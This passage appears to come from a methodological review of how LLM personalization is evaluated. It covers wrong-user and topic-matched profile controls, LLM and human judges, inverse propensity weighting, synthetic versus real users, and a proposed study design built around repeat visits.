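| No profile | The prompt alone | The model expects a profile, or misses useful examples of the task |
| Random user | The usual format of a profile | The topics differ, and the new ones may mislead the model |
| Similar user | The format and many of the topics | Some topics still differ |
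| Composite of other users' records, matched on topic | The format and nearly all the topics | The records come from several people and may be inconsistent |
| Scrambled profile | The kinds of detail in a profile | The details may not fit together |

Choosing a more similar user removes more of the topic difference, but it can also remove the difference in preferences. If two keen bakers both want instructions without theory, swapping their profiles should change nothing, even for a model that infers preferences perfectly. A small loss from swapping in a similar user's profile can therefore mean that the model ignores individual preferences or that the two users share them.

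### A loss that came mostly from the topic

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares several replacements for the user's profile on a news task from LaMP, a collection of personalization tests. The model reads an article and assigns it to one of 15 categories. The profile contains six earlier articles from the same user, without their categories. A small trained network compresses these articles into eight vectors and passes them to a 3-billion-parameter language model whose weights stay fixed. The researchers trained this system three times and tested each version on 1,605 articles from 323 users, changing only the profile.

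To find similar users, they represented each history as a vector and paired users to maximize total similarity. To build a composite, they picked six articles from other users so that the articles' average vector was close to that of the real history. A second composite also matched the category of each of the six articles.

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
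| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite matched on text and category | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None, using a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |

The loss was ten points when the replacement profile was chosen at random, but only about one point when it covered the same topics. An experimenter who ran only the random swap could have concluded that knowing the user adds ten points.

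Romanova and colleagues also gave the model just the six category labels, with no article text. Accuracy was 76.7 percent with the user's own labels and 68.0 percent with a random user's. This 8.7-point drop is 86 percent of the drop from swapping full histories. A person's usual topics are personal information of a kind, but a personalized assistant would need to know much more, and any user with the same interests could supply the same labels.

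Results for individual articles also suggest topic matching. Compared with giving the same model no history, giving it the user's history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the history included the correct category and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when it didn't. On the 183 articles whose correct category appeared in the similar user's history but not in the user's own, the model did 4.6 points better with the similar user's history than with the user's own.

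The remaining 0.9 points might reflect knowledge of the person, but the evidence is weak. Resampling both training runs and users gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, but an interval based only on the three training runs is −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero. The composite's six articles also came from 5.8 different people on average, so some of the loss may be due to inconsistency among the articles.

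The effect also depends on how many records are replaced. Replacing one or two of the six articles with articles from a random user lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while replacing four lowered it by 4.5 points and replacing all six lowered it by 10.1. A control that swaps only one record can therefore miss a model's dependence on the history as a whole.

### Separating benefit from harm

A random profile can do worse than no profile at all. If $A$ is accuracy, the loss from a random swap has two parts:

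$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{random}} = (A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{random}})$$

The first bracket is the benefit of the right history (2.3 points), and the second is the harm from the wrong one (7.9 points). Both are measured against the model trained without histories, and before rounding they add up to a loss of 10.1 points. More than three quarters of that loss comes from giving the model the wrong user's history, which a working product would not normally do.

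The measured benefit depends on the baseline. Removing the history only at test time suggests a benefit of 4.8 points, about twice as much, because the model had learned to rely on the history. In the reverse comparison, one of the models trained without histories produced no valid category labels when the researchers gave it histories.

A model that reads the profile as ordinary text in its prompt needs no training for either condition. In that setup, the same language model scored 66.2 percent with the user's own history, 63.9 percent with a similar user's, 60.7 percent with none and 58.3 percent with a random user's. The order is the same, but here the user's own history raises the score by 5.5 points over no history, while a random user's lowers it by only 2.4.

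Histories can also disrupt the format of the answer. When Romanova and colleagues added users' own histories as text to a paper-title writing task, word overlap with the real titles fell from 35 to 19 on a 100-point scale. When the task was predicting star ratings, the average error rose, mostly because the model more often failed to answer with a plain number. Experimenters should therefore report the share of valid answers under each profile, because a formatting failure may otherwise be mistaken for a loss of knowledge about the user.

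Swapping the history made almost no difference on the four other LaMP tasks tested with the trained system. For example, accuracy at choosing which paper an author would cite was 67.1 percent with the right history and 67.0 percent with a random one. These results don't show whether the histories lacked useful information or the model failed to use it.

### Users the model has already seen

All 323 users in the news test also appeared in the full training data, so the model could have learned what each user's articles tend to be about. Romanova and colleagues therefore trained new models on half the users and tested them on both halves. The table shows how many points the models lost when the researchers replaced the user's own history, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

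| Replacement | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite matched on text and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| None, removed only at test time | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For new users, swapping in a random user's history still lowered performance by nearly eight points, but the user's own history had no clear advantage over a similar user's history or no history at all. The intervals are wide enough to allow a benefit of about two points, so the user's own history could still help.

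In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained the model with the wrong histories, replacing each user's articles with those of one similar user throughout. Accuracy was 78.9 percent, almost as high as when they trained it with the right histories. When they gave this model the right histories, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. The model may have learned to recognise each user by the substitute history, much as it could by an account number. It may also have learned from the topics in those articles, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, swapping profiles can lower accuracy just because the new profile differs from the one used in training.

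A small test on movie tagging, again with new users, shows that a comparison with no profile can be misleading. Accuracy was 50.0 percent with the user's own history, 50.1 percent with a similar user's, 49.6 percent with a random user's and 45.1 percent with none. Having some history raised accuracy by about five points, but whose history it was made little difference. The test used one training run and did not include a model trained without histories.

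When each user has only a few test articles, chance alone can make a few people appear to benefit greatly from personalization, which makes it hard to tell who benefits most. In the news test, each user had about five articles, and a tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect. When Romanova and colleagues simulated users who all had the same underlying effect, the results were almost as concentrated.

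### Matching one record at a time

It is easier to find a close match for one record than for a whole profile. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used such matches to train ENOUGH, a system that picks records from a user's history and stops when more are unlikely to help. For each record, they looked for three from other people with the same task and similar content, length, date and relevance to the prompt. They did not match on what the person did. In movie tagging, for example, a record contains a film's description and the user's tag for it, so its match is a similar film tagged by someone else.

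They measure how much each record raises the generator's average log-probability, per token, of the response the user actually gave. Let $a$ be the change from adding the user's record to the rest of the profile, and $c_k$ the change from adding matched record $k$ in its place. The part specific to the user is

$$\max(a, 0) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max(c_k, 0)$$

Suppose the user's record adds 0.04, and the three matched records add 0.03, add 0.01 and subtract 0.05. Subtracting the average of the matched records from 0.04 gives 0.043, which is more than the user's record added. The formula counts the harmful match as zero and gives 0.027. This avoids the problem with the random swap in the news test, where a misleading replacement can make the user's record look more personal.

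The table shows how replacing the user's records affects a fixed generator, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The quality index combines six LaMP tasks and equals 100 when the generator receives the user's own records.

| Profile | Quality index | Gain in log-probability over no profile |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own records | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 |
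| The user's own records, with the actions shuffled | 98.7 | 0.018 |
| Random records from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

Matched records from other people preserved almost 60 percent of the gain, so much of the benefit came from having relevant examples. Shuffling the actions keeps the user's topics and responses but pairs them wrongly, such as by attaching a headline to the wrong article. Shuffling caused a larger loss, which suggests that the generator uses the link between topic and response. But wrongly paired examples would probably confuse it no matter who wrote them.

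Liu and colleagues describe a further control as reassigning the labels that record who owns each item, while leaving the items unchanged. The generator's prompt does not contain these labels, so the generator's gain should have stayed the same, but it fell to 0.011. Either the control also changed which records the generator received, or the procedure itself caused some of the apparent loss.

They caution that these comparisons measure the effect of replacing records in this generator's prompt and don't establish a causal effect of user identity or preferences. Other people's records may differ in ways the matching ignored, such as writing quality. The matching also found three suitable replacements for only 87.5 percent of the selected records, and the rest may be the most distinctive.

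In the study's blind human ratings, three annotators compared ENOUGH with a rival method on 200 headlines and 200 paraphrased tweets. They found ENOUGH's version more consistent with the user's style in about 61 percent of cases and less consistent in about 18 percent. Both methods drew on the right user's history, so the ratings show that people notice better selection of records. Testing whether people notice the right user would require annotators to compare responses written from the user's own records with responses written from the matched ones.

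### When similar users do the most damage

In the news test, more similar users made better substitutes. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) found the opposite on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Its system, also called PRIME, ranks the replies to a post by how likely they are to persuade the post's author. It represents the author with a written summary and a small set of extra weights trained on that person's past discussions. The researchers swapped in another user's summary and weights, choosing users at four levels of similarity to the author. Every swap lowered performance, but the drop was largest with similar users and smaller with dissimilar ones.

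They suggest that two people can discuss the same subjects and still find different arguments convincing. A similar user's profile then leads the model to confidently apply the wrong preferences, while a very different profile has little bearing on the post, so the model falls back on general knowledge. The task may also contribute to the reversal. All the candidate replies answer the same post, so knowing a user's usual topics does little to identify the persuasive one, whereas in the news test the correct answer was the topic itself.

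The test had only 133 posts by 41 people, so even the order of the four levels is uncertain. If the correct reply is among the top three for about 45 percent of posts, the standard error is more than four percentage points. The system also did better with a dissimilar user's profile than the original model did without personalization, so some of its improvement doesn't require the right user's profile. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that PRIME writes before it answers. They interpret the losses as proof that the system captures each user's preferences, but measuring how much it captures would require a comparison with equally trained weights that belong to no particular user.

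### Swapping the profile that the judge sees

The same control can test a judge. *UXBench Pro* contains 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. Each request comes with a profile of seven broad facts, including the user's age group, region, schooling and habits of liking or disliking responses. Seven assistants answered with and without the profile, and a reward model compared the answers. The reward model preferred the profile-free answers in 62.5 percent of comparisons when it could not see the profile and 54.8 percent when it could.

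Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed only 57 percent of the 7.7-point shift. The other 43 percent, about 3.3 points, remained even though the profile no longer matched the user. A study that compared only a judge with the profile and a judge without it would have counted those points as personalization. The share due to a true match varied from 66 percent for users who often gave feedback to 34 percent for those who gave none.

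These preferences came from an evaluator model, not from the users. On 800 pairs for which the users' choices were known, the evaluator matched those choices 76.9 percent of the time without the profile and 81.9 percent with it. Human annotators matched them 82.7 percent of the time.

Personalized answers did about as well as profile-free ones at the start of a conversation, winning 50.2 percent of comparisons. They won only 41.2 percent when there had been earlier turns. Those turns may already have shown what the user wanted, and the assistant might have done better to ignore the profile.

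### Details that should change nothing

In a wrong-user control, a change in performance counts as evidence of personalization, so the control can't detect a model that also reacts to irrelevant details. An experimenter can test for this by adding such a detail to the bread user's profile, for example that she drives a blue car, and comparing the responses written with and without it. They should differ no more than two responses written from the same profile. For a reward model, the gap between the scores of two responses should hardly change.

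*UXBench Pro* shows that a profile can help with one kind of judgment but not others. On pairs where the better response suited the user's preferred style, adding the profile raised the accuracy of all 19 evaluators, by 10.7 points on average. On pairs that depended on the user's present state or underlying need, average accuracy fell by 0.7 and 1.9 points, respectively.

*Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) tests change and restraint on the same prompts, using a benchmark of 64 rewriting tasks, each with four preferences that relate to the request in different ways. In one task, the model must announce that a workshop has moved to another room, and the request suggests opening with the new room and start time. Suppose the request also sets a strict limit of 80 words. The trade-off in the table is the benchmark's own example, and the other preferences illustrate its definitions.

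| Relation to the request | Example of a preference | What the response should do |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Direct sentences | Follow it |
| Trade-off | The reason for the move before the new details | Follow it as far as possible at little cost to the notice |
| Direct conflict | Long, detailed explanations | Set it aside and keep to the limit |
| Irrelevant | Jokes in birthday messages | Ignore it |

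One LLM judge rates how well the response does the task, without seeing the profile. Separately, it rates how clearly the response shows the preference. Both ratings are necessary when the preference conflicts with the request. A 200-word notice full of explanation fails because the model followed the profile. A notice that leaves out the start time also fails, but possibly for a reason unrelated to the profile.

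GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same on the trade-offs, meeting both the task's requirements and the preference in 67.7 and 67.2 percent of responses, respectively. In direct conflicts, the judge found that the DeepSeek model broke a requirement by following the preference in 19 of 192 responses (9.9 percent), while the GPT model never did. A test that only measured how often models follow preferences would not have shown this difference.

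Meeting both demands can also make a response worse. Ji and colleagues found that a higher success rate on trade-offs sometimes came with a greater loss of quality compared with responses written without a profile. For example, a notice can contain every required fact but make the new room number hard to find by surrounding it with the kind of explanation the user generally likes.

The judge confirmed no case of a model applying an irrelevant preference, although it couldn't settle some responses. Each model faced only 64 irrelevant preferences, so a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of almost 5 percent. The preferences may also be unusually easy to ignore. The one about room notices, for example, begins by naming the kind of text it applies to, whereas a preference inferred from past behaviour has no such label.

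The benchmark also varies how much the profile contains. The model receives no profile, the one preference alone, that preference with the user's other writing preferences, or all the writing preferences with unrelated personal details. Comparing the last two conditions tests whether the unrelated details change anything. To conclude that they don't, the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a change would matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small.

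### Choosing the controls

For most tests, the experimenter should compare the model's responses given the user's own profile with its responses given no profile, a topic-matched profile from another user, and the user's own profile plus an irrelevant detail. The test users should not appear in the training data. If the model was trained to use profiles, the no-profile comparison should use a separate version trained without them. Adding a random user's profile is mainly useful for checking that the model uses profiles at all.

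If the user's own profile beats the no-profile baseline but not the matched profile, the model is probably benefiting from relevant topics or examples. If it beats the matched profile but not the baseline, the model distinguishes between users without serving this one any better. A claim of useful personalization requires the user's own profile to beat both and the irrelevant detail to leave the result unchanged.

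## What real users' judgments add, and what they cannot supply

Only the person who asked a question can say whether the answer suits her, so tests built on synthetic users and LLM judges eventually need real people to confirm them. A company may have records of millions of requests to its assistant, but those records almost never contain a counterfactual response set. Each person asks her own questions, sees one response or a few, and usually leaves no rating. Even if two people both ask why their bread is dense, the company might know only that one received instructions and pressed the thumbs-up, while the other received an explanation and pressed nothing. It would not know what either of them wanted, or how much either would have liked the other's answer.

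Data collected for research often has the same gap. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed several people's judgments of the same responses. PRISM's design prevents different users from judging the same prompts, so they could not use its rankings directly. They had a language model play PRISM's participants and supply 50 judgments for each pair of responses, which means the preferences came from the model even though the profiles came from real people.

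Most people also leave too short a record to show what they like. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* grouped WildChat's conversations by IP address, which identifies users only approximately. Of the 92,557 users left after the paper removed scripted accounts, only 16,573 had at least three conversations and more than 15 messages.

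### Estimating from a log

Inverse propensity weighting is a standard way to use an old system's logged ratings to estimate how an untried system would have performed. It gives more weight to ratings of responses that the old system was less likely to show.

Suppose a company wants to know how much users would like an assistant that always gives short answers. The company's log from its old system covers 500 simple questions and 500 hard ones. That system gave short answers to 80 percent of the simple questions and 20 percent of the hard ones, and every user left a rating.

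| Questions | Short answers shown | Thumbs-up | Weight of each | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simple | 400 | 360 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 450 |
| 500 hard | 100 | 50 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 250 |

Users liked 410 of the 500 short answers they saw, or 82 percent. But that figure comes mostly from simple questions, where short answers work well. The weighted total is 700 out of 1,000, so the estimate for the new system is 70 percent. In general, for $n$ requests,

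$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb{I}(y_i = y_i^*)}{\mu_i}\, r_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the response the user saw, $y_i^*$ is the one the new system would give, $\mu_i$ is the old system's probability of showing $y_i$, and $r_i$ is the rating. The estimate is right on average because a response with probability $\mu_i$ appears in a fraction $\mu_i$ of cases, and each appearance counts $1/\mu_i$ times.

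The method fails for responses that the old system never showed. If that system never gave short answers to hard questions, those questions add nothing to the sum, and the formula gives 45 percent, as if every such answer would have failed. The true figure could be anywhere between 45 and 95 percent, and no weight can replace the missing ratings. Very rare responses are almost as big a problem. If one hard question in 100 received a short answer, the log would contain about five such ratings, each counting 100 times, and one extra thumbs-up would raise the estimate by ten points.

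Nearly every free-text response is improbable. If a generator gave each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer would have a probability of about two in ten billion. Weighting is therefore practical for a choice among a few options, such as a short or a long style, but not among exact texts.

The weights also correct only for how the system chose which responses to show. If annoyed users leave ratings more often than satisfied ones, the experimenter also needs the probability that each user leaves a rating. The system doesn't control that probability, so it can only be estimated. Even with a perfect estimate, the experimenter would learn only how the same user would rate a different response. A counterfactual evaluation of personalization also needs users with different, known preferences on the same prompt, but people who like theory may ask different questions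 from people who like instructions.

### Randomizing the preferences

In tests with synthetic users, random assignment can remove a different bias. Spohn and colleagues' random table of preferences cancels the judge's general taste in responses and makes stereotypes about who likes what useless. It does not address bias in logs, because the benchmark contains no real users' choices. Models write the users' messages and rate the responses.

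In their results, an instruction to pretend to know the user more than doubled one personalization rating, but reversing half of the qualities at random, as the table does on average, kept the score near the midpoint of 5.5.

In the main experiment, each user had one of ten writing traits and a history of two prompts. The personalization methods learned from 4,000 synthetic users, and Spohn and colleagues tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows the ratio of wins to losses for personalized responses against ordinary ones.

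| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Examples from similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Classifier that predicts a style instruction | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Style instruction based on the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The unpersonalized model wins about as often as it loses, as the theory predicts. With Qwen, the classifier won 64 percent of the comparisons that had a winner (a win-to-loss ratio of 1.79), compared with 74 percent when using the true preference. The classifier's share rose to 69 percent with four past prompts instead of two. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in inferring the preference.

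The benchmark deliberately randomizes the link between a user's writing and her taste, so methods have to learn it from the training users' ratings. This tests whether a method can learn such a link, but only real people can show whether enthusiastic and dry writers want different responses.

### Three stages with real conversations

*Re-Centering Humans* studies personalization in three stages. The first extracts a user's attributes from past conversations, the second selects those that matter for a new prompt, and the third uses them to write a response. The data covers 50 real users and 550 conversations, although the annotation used 47 of the WildChat users.

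For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed each user's attributes, such as a liking for bullet points or a job as a Java developer. Three annotators checked 1,983 attributes from 77 users against the conversations. Forty-seven of the users were real, and 30 came from three synthetic datasets. The annotators found an additional 22 percent of attributes problematic when the conversations were real. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.314.

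GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had doubted or rejected. In 54 percent of cases, the extraction model had generalized too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16 percent, it had attributed details of the task to the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

Unlike a synthetic user's profile, which is correct by definition, a real user's profile may be wrong, so a model can fail the user by following it faithfully. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag doubtful attributes and had the extraction model revise them. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58 percent to more than 90 percent.

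Real users were not automatically more varied than synthetic ones, either. Many WildChat users talk about little except code. The average distance between users' attributes was 0.656 for WildChat and between 0.649 and 0.706 for the three synthetic datasets. WildChat exceeded all three, at 0.737, only after the researchers filtered it and picked a varied subset.

#### Which attributes matter

In the second stage, annotators and five language models decided whether each attribute should influence the response to a prompt. The models marked far more attributes as relevant than the annotators did. They also agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.597) than the annotators agreed among themselves (0.426) or with the models (0.300). Agreement among several models therefore cannot replace a person's judgment.

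The task's wording may partly explain why the models marked so many more attributes as relevant. The instructions call for a "yes" if the attribute would change the response in any way, including its tone or examples, and a "no" only if it would have no effect. A model that marks half the attributes as relevant may be applying those words more literally than people do. One untrained model marked being creative as relevant to a question about modes and scales in music because a creative person might like more examples. That reason fits the instructions, though it is a poor one for changing the answer.

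According to a screenshot caption, the annotation screen showed the models' votes for reference. If annotators saw those votes throughout the study, their answers were not independent of the models', and the real gap could be larger.

#### Who judged the responses

In the third stage, five models received the attributes that most annotators considered relevant, and each model wrote a personalized response and a generic one. For 80 items, the same three annotators compared the two responses without knowing which was which. They rated each relevant attribute separately, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). In 54.6 percent of cases, the personalized response was no better than the generic one.

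The figure counts neutral ratings of 3 as "no better", so it does not mean that people usually preferred the generic response. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization. The percentage probably counts ratings rather than responses, because it matches 601 of the 1,101 individual ratings but no whole number of the 80 items. Items had between four and five relevant attributes on average, so a response that used one attribute very well and ignored the others could receive one high rating and several neutral ones.

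The annotators were paid participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, who read a list of a user's attributes and judged the responses on the user's behalf. The prompts came from LIMA, a collection of instructions for training models, so the WildChat users had not necessarily asked those questions, and they never saw the responses. The result shows that strangers saw little benefit in these responses for a person with those attributes, but not whether that person would have seen more. The researchers acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

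LLM judges rated the same responses more favourably, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. The three best judges' ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.38 with the annotators' average. The correlation between two annotators' ratings was only 0.325, which implies that a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the first three. The best LLM judges were therefore not far behind another stranger at ranking the responses, but they overstated how much personalization helped.

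Several open-weight models, acting as judges, also gave higher ratings to responses that openly mentioned the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such responses 0.39 points lower, while people's ratings differed by only 0.03 points between responses with and without such mentions. Models that wrote these phrases more often also tended to reward them more as judges. This pattern rests on only five models, but it is another reason not to let a model judge its own style of personalization.

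### Two studies in which people judged for themselves

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used synthetic users to train Llama 3.2 3B to personalize its responses from a few of a user's earlier choices. According to an LLM judge, the personalized responses beat those of the original model 87 percent of the time on average across three kinds of task. The researchers also recruited 50 people through Prolific for a study that used 11 questions. Each participant first chose between pairs of responses, which gave the model a record of their preferences, and then compared new responses to other questions. Participants preferred the personalized response to the original model's response 68.2 percent of the time, and to the response of a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data 72.3 percent of the time. The headline figure of 70 percent combines these two results.

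With synthetic users, the method won 82.6 percent of comparisons on the general questions used to train the model for the human study, or 90.3 percent if the model first wrote a description of the user. These figures are more comparable to the human study's results than the 87 percent, which includes tasks such as imitating movie reviews and explaining science to children.

Part of that success may come from responses that are better for everyone. The same results table lists a model at 72.4 percent, labelled only with its training objective, IPO. If that model had no access to the user's choices, as the label suggests, ordinary preference training produced more than two thirds of the gain over 50 percent. Stronger models also wrote many of the training responses. The participants did not compare the personalized model with such an IPO model, so we can't tell how much of their 68.2 percent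 reflects personal fit and how much reflects general improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues started with a stronger baseline, GPT-4o. Their method, PReF, represents a user's taste as a weighted sum of several reward functions, here learned from synthetic users with preferences such as formal or humorous answers. In the Pref-LaMP test, the same method ranked authors' titles barely better than chance. Volunteers compared 30 pairs of responses. An algorithm picked the first 15 pairs to be as informative as possible, and the volunteers' choices determined the weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's answer and a personalized revision of it. They preferred the revision 67 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 57.4 to 76.6 percent).

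The paper gives the number of volunteers as 28 in one passage and 25 in another. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Some chose the personalized answer almost every time, and others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of style preferences included none that the indifferent volunteers cared about.

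| | *Re-Centering Humans* | Singh and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Three annotators, for other people | 50 participants, for themselves | 28 volunteers, for themselves |
| Evidence about the user | Attributes from old conversations | Choices made for the study | 15 choices picked to be informative |
| Questions | General instructions | Everyday questions, as for recommendations | General instructions |
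| Comparison response | The same model's generic response | The untuned 3B model's response | GPT-4o's response before revision |
| Preferred the personalized response | 45.4% of ratings, with neutral ones counted against it | 68.2% | 67% |

These percentages are compatible. If a fifth of the ratings in *Re-Centering Humans* were neutral, the personalized response would have won 57 percent of the rest, which is closer to the other two results. The other studies also asked participants, who knew what they liked, to choose directly between responses. Those choices are much better evidence of taste than a remark in an old conversation.

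In both studies with willing participants, real people preferred the personalized response less often than synthetic users did. With synthetic users, PReF won 83 percent of comparisons after ten choices and 85 percent after 20, so both methods' win rates were roughly 15 points or more lower with real people. The methods may fit real people less well, or real people may be less consistent. If a person truly prefers the personalized answer 84 percent of the time but picks the one she likes less in one comparison out of five, she would choose the personalized answer only 70 percent of the time ($0.84 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 0.2$). Nobody in either study judged the same pair twice to check for consistency, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

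Neither study compared a participant's personalized response with one written for another participant. This matters especially for PReF, where the system picked the personalized answer from a large pool of revisions but the baseline was a first draft. People may like a good revision whoever it was meant for. Showing each volunteer some revisions picked for other volunteers would have tested this with little extra work.

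### How much people disagree

Personalization can help only where people want different things, and datasets differ widely in how much their users' preferences diverge. *When Personalization Meets Reality* compares three datasets. P-SOUPS is synthetic and has three pairs of opposite preferences, including a preference for unfriendly answers. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models in place of human users. The third contains real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, made by the five workers who completed the most comparisons.

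| Dataset | Users | At least one user disagrees | At least 30% disagree with the majority | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 synthetic | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 synthetic | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The middle columns can give opposite impressions. In Personal-LLM, the eight users disagree on 87 percent of the pairs, but on most of those only one or two differ from the rest. One user agrees with the majority only 33 percent of the time and may account for much of the disagreement. Real workers disagreed about fewer pairs, but their disagreements more often split the group.

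The gains from personalization followed the same order and were largest on P-SOUPS. On the Reddit summaries, most methods did about as well as an ordinary reward model. A developer who tested only on P-SOUPS would expect far more from personalization than these five workers would have noticed. With the two synthetic datasets, training on one user's choices also made reward models worse at judging safety and reasoning, by up to 20 percent, while with the Reddit data those abilities hardly changed.

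The researchers describe the room for personalization as the gap between how well a model can predict a user's choices without knowing the user and how consistently the user chooses. If the majority's choice predicts a Reddit worker's choice 81 to 87 percent of the time, and the worker's inconsistency keeps any model from exceeding 90 percent, personalization could add three to nine percentage points.

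Both limits are uncertain, however. The majority includes the worker's own vote, which raises agreement, so even five people who answered every pair at random would each match the majority 69 percent of the time. The researchers base their upper limit of 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different questions in a survey correlate. An alpha of 0.9 doesn't mean that a person repeats 90 percent of her choices. The results table has only a question mark for the workers' actual consistency.

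Synthetic users are consistent only if their descriptions are detailed enough. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same pairs repeatedly on behalf of invented people. At first, its answers were about as uncertain as a 66–34 split. They then had the model add a detail whenever a description lacked the information to settle a choice, and the uncertainty fell to that of a 97–3 split. The added details make the labels reliable, but they also give the synthetic users firm opinions on matters that many real people have never considered.

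### A combined design

A study with real people could supply most of what logs and synthetic users lack. Several people would judge the same responses, state their preferences, and return later to judge some of the responses again.

The experimenter starts with prompts that many people might ask, such as the one about dense bread, and asks each participant which of them she would ask. Before she sees any responses, she writes down what she would want from an answer. She also makes about 15 choices on unrelated questions, which become her feedback history. The model under test can then receive her stated preference in one condition and only her history in another.

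Each participant then judges at least three responses to every prompt, in random order: one written for her, one written for another participant with a different stated preference, and a generic one. This is cross-scoring with users instead of an LLM as the judges.

Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking each person for more judgments. The interval that Shenfeld and colleagues report implies that the volunteers' individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, and that only a small part of this spread came from each person making just 15 comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons per person would shrink the interval by about a tenth, while quadrupling the number of people would halve it.

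The return visit is necessary because the experimenter can't tell a careless choice from an unusual preference after one visit. Suppose that 40 participants all prefer the bread instructions, but each carelessly picks the explanation one time in five. About eight will pick it on the first visit, and the experimenter may take them for users with the opposite preference. On the second visit, six or seven of those eight will pick the instructions. If they had wanted the explanation, most of them would have picked it again. The experimenter should therefore use the first visit to find people who disagree and the second to label their preferences when building a counterfactual response set from real choices. Otherwise, many of the disagreements in the set will be due to chance.

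Repeated choices also show how well any model could do. Suppose participants repeat 82 percent of their choices. If they are equally sure about every pair, each choice matches their usual preference with probability $c$, where

$$c^2 + (1-c)^2 = 0.82$$

The solution is $c = 0.9$, so a perfect model would correctly predict 90 percent of single choices. If participants are instead certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest, the limit is 82 percent, and a model that scores 80 percent can improve by at most 2 percentage points. The *PersonaJudge* data lacked the repeated choices needed for this calculation.

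The second visit should come late enough for participants to forget their answers, but not so late that their preferences have changed. Two weeks is a reasonable starting point. The experimenter should also ask about major events between visits, since participants in the *HorizonBench* study sometimes changed several preferences at once after one.

A company could run part of this study inside its product. For users who agree to take part, the assistant could give either the instructions or the explanation, each with a recorded probability of one half. Every user could then receive either response, as inverse propensity weighting requires, and no rating would get a weight above two. The company would still have to ask users what they wanted and follow up with those who left no rating.

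Even this design can't change one preference while keeping everything else about a person the same. If two participants choose opposite answers about bread, the reason may be that one has baked for years and already knows the instructions. A synthetic user has no such history unless the experimenter writes one, so the experimenter can test synthetic copies of the participants, defined only by the preferences they wrote down, on the same responses. If a participant wrote that she wanted instructions but chose the explanation on both visits, her synthetic copy would have the wrong label. The share of participants like her estimates how often labels based on stated preferences would mislead a test.
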